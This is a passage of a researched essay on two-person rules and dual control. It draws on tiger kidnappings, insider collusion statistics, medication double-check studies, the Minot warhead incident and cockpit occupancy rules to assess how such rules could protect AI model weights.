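McMullan and Ward went to work separately on Monday, carrying phones from the gang. At about 6 p.m. one of them took a bag containing roughly £1 million to a street behind the bank, according to The Irish Times' *IRA emerged as chief suspect in £26.5m Northern Bank robbery*. He handed it to a gang member and went back inside. The handover was a test, and the gang sent a van only after deciding that nobody had alerted the police, according to Pogatchnik's *A perfect crime* (2004). The two men used codes to open an outer steel door and then an inner one, and the van left with one load of cash and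 returned for another. The guards thought the men were taking out rubbish. Police said that no robber entered the bank.

The gang told the men not to call the police until 11 p.m. and released McMullan's wife in a forest. Ward's family had been captive for about 24 hours.

The robbers took £26.5 million. The official body monitoring Northern Ireland's paramilitary groups concluded that the Provisional IRA was responsible, according to extracts in The Irish Times' *International Monitoring Commission*. The IRA denied it. Prosecutors accused Ward of being the gang's inside man, mainly because a late change to the rota had put him on duty that Monday. Their case collapsed in 2008 when evidence about the rota undermined it, and the judge found him not guilty, The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast* reports. Courts have convicted people of other offences uncovered during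 the investigation, including money laundering, but nobody of the robbery.

Dual control failed to stop the robbery because the gang could threaten both keyholders in the same way. The gang needed to know which two people would have the keys, but it did not need to touch a key. When staff are paired at random, two dishonest insiders are much rarer than one, but this gives no protection against a gang that chooses its victims. Having a second keyholder may even have made it harder to refuse, because if McMullan had raised the alarm, he would have endangered Ward's family as well as his own wife.

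### When one family is enough

In February 2006 a gang kidnapped the manager of a Securitas cash depot in Tonbridge, England, on his way home from work, then seized his wife and child. He was the only employee the gang coerced by taking his family. That night, a control-room operator let him in with a man dressed as a police officer, and the rest of the gang followed. They tied up 14 employees at gunpoint, according to The Independent's *Gang members in £53m heist lose appeal*. Having a second person control the door gave little protection because the manager was familiar and appeared to have a police escort.

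Kent Police put the theft at almost £53 million. About £21 million was recovered, according to the BBC's *Man jailed over £53m Securitas raid refused parole*. Several members of the gang received long sentences. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two of them, Lea Rusha and Jetmir Bucpapa, but replaced Bucpapa's indeterminate sentence with 30 years. Vaughan's *Member of gang behind UK's biggest cash robbery approved for release* (2026) reports that the Parole Board approved Rusha's release in March 2026.

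Three years after the Securitas robbery, a gang in Ireland coerced one Bank of Ireland employee, Shane Travers. The gang took his partner, her mother and a five-year-old boy hostage, according to RTÉ, and sent him to the bank's cash center in Dublin. He showed colleagues a photograph of the hostages, and they helped him collect €7.66 million, which he handed over at a railway station. The Irish Times' *Five-year sentence for part in €7.66m bank robbery* reports that police caught one man with €1.74 million later that day. The man received five years for handling stolen money, and police accepted that he had not known about the hostages.

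Travers's colleagues helped even though no one had pointed a gun at them and their own families were safe. A quorum of three or five people might respond to the same photograph in the same way, so requiring more approvals does not necessarily force a gang to take more hostages.

### Kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders

Anyone who has the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can send its contents elsewhere within minutes, and no bank can reverse the transfer. A gang that forces someone to hand over the key does not need a van or an employee with access to a vault. RTL's *Dans l'enfer des cryptorapts* counts 147 kidnappings or attempted kidnappings linked to cryptocurrency in France since 2023. Authorities have charged 88 people, more than ten of them minors.

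On 8 January 2026, five men held a couple and their three children at home near Le Mans for 40 minutes to get an access code. Police detained seven suspects in November (Loupia, *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto*, 2026). In September, four hooded men broke into a family's home near Lens and forced the father to transfer €40,000 (RTL, *Pas-de-Calais : une famille séquestrée à son domicile*, 2026). That month, police arrested four people suspected of ordering kidnappings, three of whom had allegedly run the network from prison through social media (Loupia, *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d'enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies*, 2026).

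Some wallets need several keys to approve a payment, such as two out of three. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) recommends dividing key material among people and places as a defense against coercion. There is little public evidence on whether this has helped victims, but its effect probably depends on where the keys are. If a couple keep both keys at home, a gang can get them in one break-in. If the second key is with a lawyer in another city, a gang that stays for 40 minutes may leave with nothing, although it might hurt the owner before believing that the key is elsewhere. Shared control is weaker against a ransom demand because the other keyholders may decide to pay.

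### Silent alarms

A countermeasure might make a tiger kidnapping fail, slow it down or only force the gang to take more hostages. A duress code or hidden panic button is meant to make the kidnapping fail by alerting the police while the employee appears to cooperate.

Ward's barrister claimed in court that a panic button at Northern Bank was not connected and that an alarm at the entrance had never been activated, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*. McMullan said he had not known about either problem. A working button might not have helped, because he believed his wife would die if he used it. At the Securitas depot, staff did not raise the alarm until about half an hour after the robbers left.

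If someone sends a silent alarm, the police have to find the hostages before the gang realizes what has happened. An arrest during the handover behind Northern Bank would have warned the rest of the gang. Police could have let the £1 million go, which was less than 4 percent of the eventual loss. The choice would be harder if the first thing taken out of an AI company's building was a drive holding a complete model.

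### Delays

A time lock that keeps a vault shut until morning defeats a gang that wants to leave before dawn. The Northern Bank gang had planned to hold its hostages for about a day, so a 15-minute delay on the vault would have lengthened their captivity by only about 1 percent. A short delay matters more when the robbers are on the premises, as they were in Tonbridge.

A delay of several days could make the crime fail. Even to cover one day, the Northern Bank gang had to get Ward's relatives to contact people who might miss them, and keeping that up for a week would be much harder. If a wallet held large transfers for 48 hours and let the owner cancel them, a gang would have to stay or take a hostage away to prevent a cancellation. Either would make the victims suffer for longer.

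### A third approver elsewhere

If opening the vault also requires approval from someone in another city, the gang can take that person's family hostage too, but it would need more people and another house. The Northern Bank robbery already involved a gang of up to 20. Each additional member might talk to the police or make a mistake, so some gangs would probably give up.

Attackers have easier ways around a third approver. A coerced employee can submit a routine request with a plausible reason, which the approver may accept, or tell the truth and beg for help. The approver should check each request against a schedule that the people on site cannot change, and should not be able to approve exceptions alone. Unscheduled requests would go to a crisis team working with the police. This could make the theft fail if the team was willing to refuse while hostages were still in danger, but otherwise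 the extra approval would only make the crime take longer.

### Keeping keyholders secret

According to Ward's barrister, Northern Bank pinned its keyholder rota to the inside of a door, where the 35 or 40 people who worked in the cash center could see it, as could cleaners, security staff and delivery company staff. Ward had completed Monday's rota on Friday afternoon, which left a weekend to act on it.

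A random draw at the start of each shift would make advance planning harder. Suppose eight employees are qualified and a computer chooses two of them. There are 28 possible pairs, so a gang that seizes two families the night before has a 1 in 28 chance of controlling the right pair. If it seizes four families, they cover six of the pairs, and its chance rises to

6/28, or about 21 percent.

A gang with an informant at the bank could instead wait for the draw and seize the families while the keyholders were at work. It would have only a few hours to find two households, which would be much harder than doing so over a weekend.

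Keeping keyholders unknown to each other would prevent one from leading a gang to the other. That is possible for people who approve requests remotely, but not for partners who have to work side by side. Employees are also hard to hide from a patient gang. Securitas had trained its depot manager not to tell colleagues where he lived and to vary his route to work, but the gang still found and filmed his home, and it had an inside man at the depot. Distance may protect keyholders more dependably than secrecy. Volunteers help control the internet's root key, and the trade press has published where some of them live, but a gang trying to coerce three of them might have to operate in three countries.

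### Instructions that put life first

Irish banks and police have agreed protocols designed mainly to get hostages back safely, with arrests coming afterwards, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2011), a record of the Irish parliament. The protocols require a bank to tell the police as soon as it learns of a kidnapping. In the Bank of Ireland case, the bank appears to have taken more than two hours to do so, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ahern 'concerned' over delay in notifying gardaí about tiger raid*. The Irish Times' *Ahern seeks tiger robbery report* describes how staff also departed from the protocols when a gang held a bank official's housemate and took €200,000 from an AIB branch in Dublin.

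The Irish senator Jerry Buttimer objected that nobody would follow a protocol with a gun to their children's heads, according to The Irish Times' *Minister criticised over stance on tiger raids*. In Oireachtas (2010), the justice minister maintained that following the protocols had been proven to help police foil tiger raids. This claim is hard to check because police keep the details secret and there are few cases. Oireachtas (2009) gives an official count of five between January and 10 November of that year.

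Instructions that put employees' lives first can reduce injuries and may help police catch the attackers. They do not require employees to resist, and employers should not want resistance, so a two-person rule cannot rely on either person to block a theft once attackers have taken hostages.

### Do stronger locks put staff in danger?

Dermot Ahern, then Ireland's justice minister, argued after the Bank of Ireland robbery that improved technology had made people the easiest way in. The history of time locks offers some evidence that technology can also protect staff, since those locks removed the reason to drag a cashier to the bank at night. The effect depends on whether employees can still open the lock under threat. Under dual control with no further barrier, two people can still open it together, so the Northern Bank robbers took two families hostage instead of one.

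The usual reply is that an employee who plainly cannot open the door is a poor target. Irish banks took this approach when they agreed to limit how much cash employees could reach, according to The Irish Times' *'Tiger' kidnapping measures agreed*. An employee without access does not have to choose between the bank's money and a relative's life, and the banks hoped the limits would also help staff stay calm enough to follow the protocols.

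This protects staff only if criminals know about the limit and believe it. Shops therefore often put up signs saying that staff cannot open the safe. Criminals may also rely on old information. The robbers near Lens, for example, were after a former cryptocurrency professional, according to *Crypto : une famille séquestrée dans le Pas-de-Calais pour obtenir une rançon* (Rahmoune, 2026).

The reply is convincing for a vault or archive that nobody on site can open without help from elsewhere, and an AI company with such an archive should say so publicly. The same promise is harder to make about a running server, because technicians need to reach the hardware to repair it.

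## How often do two insiders collude?

Collusion requires both keyholders to be willing, whereas a gang can coerce two honest ones. Nobody knows how often people who guard secrets collude, but simple arithmetic shows what the rate depends on.

### Two corrupt people in one pair

Suppose each person has a probability *p* of being corrupt, meaning willing to misuse their access. If partners have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both are corrupt is *p*². Real colleagues usually have some connection, which statisticians express as a correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 0 when one partner's honesty reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 when the two are always alike. The chance that both are corrupt is then

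*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The first part is coincidence, and the second is what the connection adds. If *p* is 0.001 and ρ is 0, the answer is one in a million. If ρ is 0.05, it becomes

0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000051, or about 51 in a million.

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that a corrupt person's partner is also corrupt about 5 percent of the time, instead of the 0.1 percent expected with no correlation.

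Adding a third person does not make up for this correlation. The formula covers only pairs, but under one standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, three people with the same correlation would all be corrupt about five times in a million. Two unconnected people would both be corrupt less often than that, and they would cost less to employ.

Vetting also reduces the risk less when partners are connected. With a correlation of 0.05, halving the rate of bad insiders only halves the risk, from 51 to about 25 in a million, instead of cutting it to a quarter. A company that already vets its staff well therefore has more to gain from choosing unconnected partners than from stricter vetting.

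### What rotation changes

Now suppose that exactly two of 40 employees are corrupt and that each knows about the other. Forty people can form 780 different pairs, so a random draw puts these two together once in 780 pairings. Over 1,000 pairings, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (779/780)^1,000 ≈ 0.72, or about 72 percent.

A site that draws one pair for each of three daily shifts would reach 1,000 pairings in 11 months. A site that needed a pair only twice a week, to remove a failed drive each time, would take almost ten years. A site can therefore reduce its risk just by cutting the number of visits.

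The alternative is to draw 20 permanent pairs. The two corrupt employees would then have only a 1 in 39 chance of being partners, but if they were, they would work every shift together. Under both systems, they would share an average of about 1.3 in every 1,000 shifts. With rotation, they will probably be paired eventually but are unlikely to be paired often.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the crime. A head teller who is hiding a shortage needs a cooperative partner at every count, so rotation is a serious obstacle. Someone stealing model weights might need a cooperative partner for only one shift, because copying 2 terabytes can take about half an hour. By the arithmetic, permanent pairs are the better defense against that theft.

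The arithmetic doesn't account for the relationship between permanent partners, though. After a year together they may be friends, and a corrupt employee has had a year to try to recruit the other. Rotation takes away that time. If the draw is secret until the shift begins, it also prevents two conspirators from planning around a date. Both benefits disappear if employees can swap shifts, so a site that rotates its pairs has to control swaps as carefully as the draw.

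### What fraud investigators find

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
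| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Nearly half of the cases involved collusion. The groups stole faster than people acting alone, but their schemes did not last longer.

These figures probably overstate how common collusion is, because ACFE asked each investigator to describe only the largest case they had handled, and collusive frauds tend to be larger. Many of the accomplices were outsiders. Fellow employees made up 48 percent, vendors 29 percent and customers 11 percent. Corruption, such as a kickback, was involved in 45 percent of all cases, and it usually takes two parties whatever the employer's controls are. Dual control is not among the 18 safeguards in the survey, so the data don't show how many of these groups had to defeat it.

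The survey does include job rotation and compulsory vacations, which ACFE treats as one safeguard. Victim organizations that used it had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the others, and found the fraud in 8 months instead of 12. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguard works, because organizations with at least 100 employees were four times as likely as smaller ones to have it, and they differ in many other ways. Every organization in the survey had also suffered a fraud, so the figures don't measure how many frauds the safeguard prevented.

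Collusion also varies with circumstances. According to ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem*, which reports on ACFE's previous survey, collusion had increased for years but fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. Perhaps employees who seldom met in person had fewer chances to find out whether a colleague would collude.

### RAND's 62 crimes

*Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a study for the US Department of Energy, comes closer to the problem of guarding something dangerous. It identified 62 crimes that resembled a possible theft or act of sabotage at a nuclear weapons site. Most were at places such as banks, armored-car companies and museums. Lone insiders committed 18 of the crimes, insiders working with outsiders committed 32, and groups made up only of insiders committed 12. Eight of the 32 crimes with outsiders involved more than one insider,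 so at least two insiders took part in 20 of the 62 crimes, or about a third.

The researchers started with 97 crimes. They dropped 22, mainly because the cases were unsolved or had too little public information, and another 13 because the victims would not cooperate. They warned that their sample was selective and that none of the victims had security like a nuclear site's.

A bigger problem with using these numbers to judge a two-person rule is that the group needed a particular person's help in only 2 of the 12 insider conspiracies. In most of the others, each member could already reach the target, and Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the conspirators mainly gave each other psychological support. Under a two-person rule, an insider would have to recruit whichever colleague is on duty, which is much harder than recruiting a friend for encouragement.

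The study offers some support for having a second person. The researchers judged that a lack of shared responsibility contributed to 8 of the 62 crimes. In one, a guard working alone at an electronics warehouse invited a crime ring to take $2.7 million worth of microchips.

A two-person rule also forces a corrupt employee to approach a colleague, who may report the approach. ACFE found that 43 percent of frauds were detected through tips, and more than half of those tips came from employees. But a colleague who refuses to take part may not report the plan. An airline cargo agent in the RAND study planned a robbery of about $6 million in cash and jewels with a colleague who then backed out. The agent paid the colleague $10,000 to keep quiet, and the robbery went ahead.

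### Conspiracies at nuclear sites

Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns nuclear managers not to assume that insider conspiracies are impossible. It describes a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material. Most respondents considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together.

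Their main counterexample is from 1998, when a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. They also discuss the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own guards. In a third example, the Northern Bank robbery, the insiders acted under duress.

Bunn and Sagan say insider conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in the RAND study, but the count in the study is 12 out of 62, or 19 percent. Their case studies are better evidence that conspiracies happen than of how often they happen, because Bunn and Sagan chose the cases to illustrate mistakes and did not try to count the sites where nothing went wrong.

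Too few nuclear insider cases are known to estimate how often two insiders collude. Sagan said in CISAC's *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security* that the US nuclear industry had experienced only a few serious insider cases, and he credited its reliability programs. Some known cases cannot be classified as either collusion or one person acting alone. In 2014 an insider at the Doel-4 power plant in Belgium drained the turbine's lubricant, which shut the plant for months. Investigators had still not identified the culprit when the Nautilus Institute described the case in *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, so nobody could say whether that person had help.

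### Why fraud cases cannot give a rate for spying

Investigators can describe only discovered crimes, so their surveys may overstate or understate how common collusion is. Suppose half of all discovered frauds involve collusion. If groups are twice as likely to be caught as people acting alone, because any member may talk, then a third of all frauds are collusive. If groups are half as likely to be caught, because they can defeat more controls, the share is two-thirds.

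Even the true share would not give the chance that a particular pair is corrupt, because fraud surveys do not count the pairs who had the opportunity to steal and did not.

Solved fraud cases are a poor sample of the thefts that an AI company has most reason to fear, because spies can be harder to catch than fraudsters. Copying a file, unlike stealing money, leaves no shortage for an auditor to find, and a spy may have professional help to avoid detection.

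Records of known spies have the same gap. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008) uses a Defense Department research center's files on 173 people, drawn largely from open sources. The files omit spies who were never caught and any whom the government dealt with in secret.

*Espionage*, an article based on an earlier version of the same research, reports that 62.9 percent of the known spies had volunteered. If that is typical, foreign agencies seldom deliberately place two people in the same team. But the figure is an average over many years and targets, and an agency that badly wanted one company's model might behave differently.

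### What connects two insiders

Friends and relatives are the most obvious source of correlation. In the RAND study, most of the insiders who worked with outsiders knew their accomplices before they planned the crime. At one armored-car company, a guard who had been promoted to captain hired his son under an alias, because the son had a criminal record, and placed him where the two could rob a car together. Choosing partners at random would have made this plan much harder to carry out.

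A shared employer can also make people alike. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) describes how many advisers from the investment firm Stratton Oakmont moved to other firms after US regulators expelled it from the industry, and how their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds.

Dishonest people might choose to work together, so the researchers studied mergers, which gave some advisers new colleagues they had not chosen. Gerken said in the University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious* that this helps separate contagion from a "birds of a feather" effect. The published version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* compares branches of the same firm and concludes that coworkers influence whether an adviser commits misconduct.

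The study covers misconduct by individual advisers, so it is evidence of correlation, not of joint theft. It does point to a drawback of rotation, which introduces a dishonest employee to everyone on the roster. It also suggests that *p* can change after a company hires someone, so vetting has to continue.

A shared grievance can turn two insiders against their employer. The two guards who killed Indira Gandhi were Sikhs, and she had ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar a few months earlier. Two employees of a US nuclear power plant, both former members of the nuclear Navy, vandalized fuel to draw attention to storage practices they considered unsafe. Both had passed thorough screening, including a psychological test. At an AI company, two engineers might agree that the public had a right to a model, or that the company was about to misuse it. Neither would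 need a bribe to help steal it, and a background check would probably find nothing.

A single recruiter can connect insiders who have no ties to each other. In the RAND study, a cocaine trafficker paid two employees of a Florida bank to launder about $55 million. The recruiter may also be a colleague, as John Walker was when he brought Jerry Whitworth into his spy ring. Random pairing makes recruitment harder, because two recruits among 40 employees will seldom be on duty together. With four recruits, one random pairing in 130 will, on average, put two of them together, but the recruiter has to approach four people without anyone reporting it.

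### Pairing across teams and employers

Suppose a company uses role pairing and always matches one of 20 hardware technicians with one of 20 security officers, which allows 400 pairs. Two corrupt employees on the same team can never work together, while two on different teams meet on average once in 400 pairings.

If corrupt employees are scattered at random, these effects cancel out and the chance is still one in 780. The arrangement helps only if conspirators tend to come from the same team. If 90 percent of corrupt pairs were teammates, the chance would fall to one in 4,000. Conspirators seem likely to come from the same team, since most of the insider conspiracies in the RAND study involved coworkers, but the study did not record how many were teammates.

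Cross-team pairs also have drawbacks. A security officer may be no better than Microsoft's digital escorts at recognizing a malicious repair. Both teams have to supply someone for every shift, and the company may have to give more people access, each of whom could become an insider. People with different jobs can still collude. In another of the RAND cases, a television announcer, a stagehand, a set designer and a lottery official rigged a drawing worth $1.2 million.

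Drawing partners from different employers, as IANA does with its outside crypto officers, reduces the risk further because the partners do not share a manager, a pay dispute or a round of layoffs. Hiring a contractor as the second person seems weaker. Vendors are already common accomplices in fraud, and a contractor who depends on the company for work may hesitate to report one of its employees. Using two employees of a cloud provider keeps the AI company's own staff out of the pair, but the partners still share an employer.

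For routine repairs, the best compromise is probably to pick two qualified technicians at random from different teams. An independent outsider would make more sense for rare and dangerous tasks, such as loading a complete model onto a drive, where a day or two of delay matters less and there is time to explain what to watch for.

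## Does the second person keep watching?

A partner from another team may be honest and still spend the whole visit looking at a phone. Inattention is probably much more common than collusion, because it requires no plan or accomplice. The best measurements come from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before giving it to a patient.

### Why extra people can weaken security

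Engineers add backups because independent parts seldom fail together. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this reasoning can mislead when the backups are people. At the time, US nuclear sites were adding guards in response to the 11 September 2001 attacks.

Common-mode errors defeat several safeguards at once, as a power cut stops every smoke detector on the same circuit. Sagan argued that extra guards can introduce such errors because each guard is another potential insider threat. If one person in 1,000 would misuse their access, the chance that a site employs at least one such person is 3.9 percent with 40 employees and 7.7 percent with 80. Sagan also warned of social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect a colleague to make up for it, and overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they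 feel better protected. For example, an AI company might stop searching bags at the exit because nobody is ever alone in the server room.

Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. Sagan acknowledged that they do not show that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. But a simulation's results depend on assumptions about how guards behave, which only observation can test.

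### One independent check in a hundred

At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses of medicine. For nearly 70 percent of the doses, hospital policy required an independent double-check, in which a second nurse verifies the order, the calculation and the dose without hearing the first nurse's answers. Westbrook, who led the study, reports in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) that nurses did this only 1 percent of the time. In 93 percent of cases a second nurse took part, but the two shared information as they went. Researchers call this a primed check, because someone who has just heard the name of a drug tends to see that name on the label.

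The observers counted an error whenever a dose departed from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Where the policy required a double-check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses completed it and 71 when they skipped it or left it incomplete. A second nurse took part in more than nine out of ten required checks, so an auditor would have had no reason to suspect that the checks were achieving so little.

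The results were better when the policy let nurses decide whether to double-check. They double-checked about a quarter of those doses, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt and gets a more careful answer. But because the nurses chose which doses to check, those doses may also have differed from the others.

Other hospital evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. *Evaluating independent double checks* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) examined a children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for most high-risk drugs.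 Error rates and harm to patients did not change. However, the unit relied on staff to report errors, so unnoticed errors would be missing from the data both before and after the change.

### A trial with planted errors

Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested whether double-checking catches more errors than single-checking when the second check really is independent. In simulations, 82 nurses checked sets of medicines containing planted errors, and each pair of nurses used both methods. Single checks caught 66.3 percent of the errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7 percent.

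This is an improvement, but a smaller one than simple arithmetic predicts. If each nurse catches 66.3 percent and their misses are unrelated, a pair should catch

1 − 0.337² ≈ 0.886, or about 89 percent.

The pairs achieved about half of that expected gain. Some errors are hard for everyone to spot, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Reduced effort seems to explain some of the rest. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair.

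Double-checking helped only experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2 percent with single checks to 82.5 percent with double-checks. The rate for less experienced nurses was 73.0 percent with single checks and 67.0 percent with double-checks, a difference that could be due to chance. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

Westbrook belongs to a coalition working to end mandatory double-checks in hospitals. Westbrook also worked on the systematic review and led both the hospital study and the trial, so much of this evidence comes from one research group. ECRI defends selective use in *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, citing a simulated sepsis case from *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* by Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018). A double-check raised detection of a dosing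 error from 9 to 33 percent, and of a wrong vial from 54 to 100 percent. By analogy, a second person in a server room may be more likely to notice a missing drive than altered firmware.

### From honest mistakes to theft

Both nurses in each pair were looking for the same error, and neither was trying to hide anything from the other. If one of two technicians is a thief, only the other can catch the theft. The relevant measure is therefore how well one person watches when someone else shares the responsibility, rather than the pair's detection rate of 77.7 percent. The trial suggests that less experienced people watch worse in that position.

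A thief can also prime a partner on purpose by pointing to a drive, saying that it has failed and reading out its serial number. This seems helpful, and few colleagues would insist on starting again from the inventory. Most of the Sydney nurses shared information this way without bad intent.

On the other hand, theft may be easier to notice than a medication error, since pocketing a drive is more conspicuous than misplacing a decimal point. The hospital studies also provide little evidence about deterrence, because they cover honest mistakes, which can't be deterred.

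### Two people reading the same screen

ISMP Canada, a medication safety organization, distinguishes errors that arise in one person's mind from errors caused by the task itself, such as misreading a badly displayed number. A second person is good at catching the first kind but is likely to misread the same number, which is a small-scale example of Sagan's common-mode problem.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the aid failed to flag, and to follow the aid when other information contradicted it. Training about the bias made people less likely to follow the aid's bad instructions, but it did not help them notice what the aid had missed.

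This finding probably applies to deliberate acts better than the hospital results do, because an attacker can make the computer display false information. An insider who can edit work orders could send two honest technicians to remove a healthy drive, and both would see the same false fault on the screen. The second technician would need a separate source, such as the server's own error log, to have a chance of noticing.

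### Six warheads leave Minot

In August 2007 a B-52 bomber was due to carry two pylons, each holding six cruise missiles without warheads, from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot changed the plan to replace one of the pylons, but their daily work documents still listed the original, whose six missiles still had their nuclear warheads.

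*Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (Raaberg, 2007), which was the Air Force's own inquiry, and the Defense Science Board's report together show how many people could have stopped the unauthorized transfer of nuclear warheads from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in 2007.

| Who | Required check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Team opening the storage shelter | Shine a flashlight into a small window on every missile and read the payload label | Moved the pylon out after 22 minutes, too soon to have checked everything inside |
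| Driver towing the pylon | Verify the payload before connecting the trailer | Connected it without a proper check |
| Munitions control room | Verify the pylon's status before permitting the move | Gave permission without checking |
| Aircraft's crew chief | Verify the payload before accepting it | Did not follow the procedure |
| B-52 navigator | Check every missile | Looked at one missile, on the other pylon |

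There were other clues. Only the harmless pylon had signs, one on each side. A colleague who prepared missiles for transport warned by phone that the second pylon had not been through her shop. The man she told looked at a schedule, called the team at the shelter and accepted their explanation that he had the wrong schedule. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the missiles then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

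The bad schedule was a common-mode error, since it gave everyone the same reason to believe the missiles were harmless. The driver of the other pylon admitted skipping his check because he was sure his load was inert. Each person could also assume that someone before them had checked. Raaberg wrote that the people handling the schedule "trusted each other, but never verified" what they received.

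The procedures had been weakening for years. The Defense Science Board found that, to save time, crews had started connecting the trailer during the first check, which should take about 45 minutes. Staff had once marked harmless pylons with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a sheet of paper. The Air Force had also dropped the signed form that recorded each change of custody for bomber weapons, though it kept the form for missile warheads that left the base. Retired general Larry Welch, who led the board's inquiry, told senators the scope of nuclear inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

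Nobody at Minot meant to move a warhead, but someone who wanted to could have exploited the same habits by altering the schedule. Getting the warhead off a guarded base would have been much harder.

Missile crews had lapses too. In October 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had twice that year caught launch officers leaving the blast door of their underground center open while one of them slept. Both officers should have been awake while the door was open.

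### The second person in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended in *SIB 2015-04* that airlines keep two authorized people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant usually took their place.

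Many pilots disliked the recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit. EASA's *Summary of survey results on Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation* (2016) covers nearly 3,800 responses, 86 percent of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the results, EASA also analyzed a more balanced set of 268 responses, in which 165 respondents did not consider the measure effective and appropriate and 81 did. Across the full survey, people who saw new risks most often mentioned harm to security or safety, but also distraction, extra work and stress for cabin crew, and a lack of clear instructions for the flight attendant.

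In July 2016 EASA let each airline decide, after assessing the risks, whether to keep requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. RTÉ reported that a spokesman summed up the assessment as "how well do you know your crew".

EASA reversed its position in May 2026, and its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends two people in the cockpit at all times, though airlines can propose an alternative if they show it is equally safe. EASA's main concern now is that a pilot left alone might become incapacitated while the other is locked out. It cites four serious events since 2012, the latest on a Lufthansa flight in 2024. It also judges that having a second person has not created risks that outweigh the danger of leaving a pilot alone, based on experience in places such as the United States, China and Japan.

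The new guidance defines the second person's job as operating the door, not distracting the pilot and knowing when to raise the alarm. It calls for training and suggests at least a year's experience with the airline. Training matters even for the door, because flight attendants often learned to open it in a five-minute exercise and then forgot how, according to OPSGROUP's *Minimum cockpit occupancy new rules in Europe*.

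The evidence behind all three decisions was mostly expert judgment. The survey measured opinions, largely from the people being watched, and deliberate crashes are too rare to show whether the cockpit rule prevents them. But the rule does address deliberate acts, and a flight attendant who cannot recognize a wrong control input can still let the captain back in. The second person in a server room could have an equally simple power, such as holding the only card that opens the equipment exit.

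### What keeps people attentive

Some of the most encouraging evidence is for giving the second person a separate task. ECRI describes a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines intended for the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15 percent of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 percent when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity. This was one simulation of honest mistakes, but the difference is large. Checking a failed drive's serial number is a similar task for the second technician.

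Such tasks need to be few and specific. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation published in December 2025, participants completed a median of only one of the seven items in a double-check. Two people can also discuss a step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognizing the mistake.

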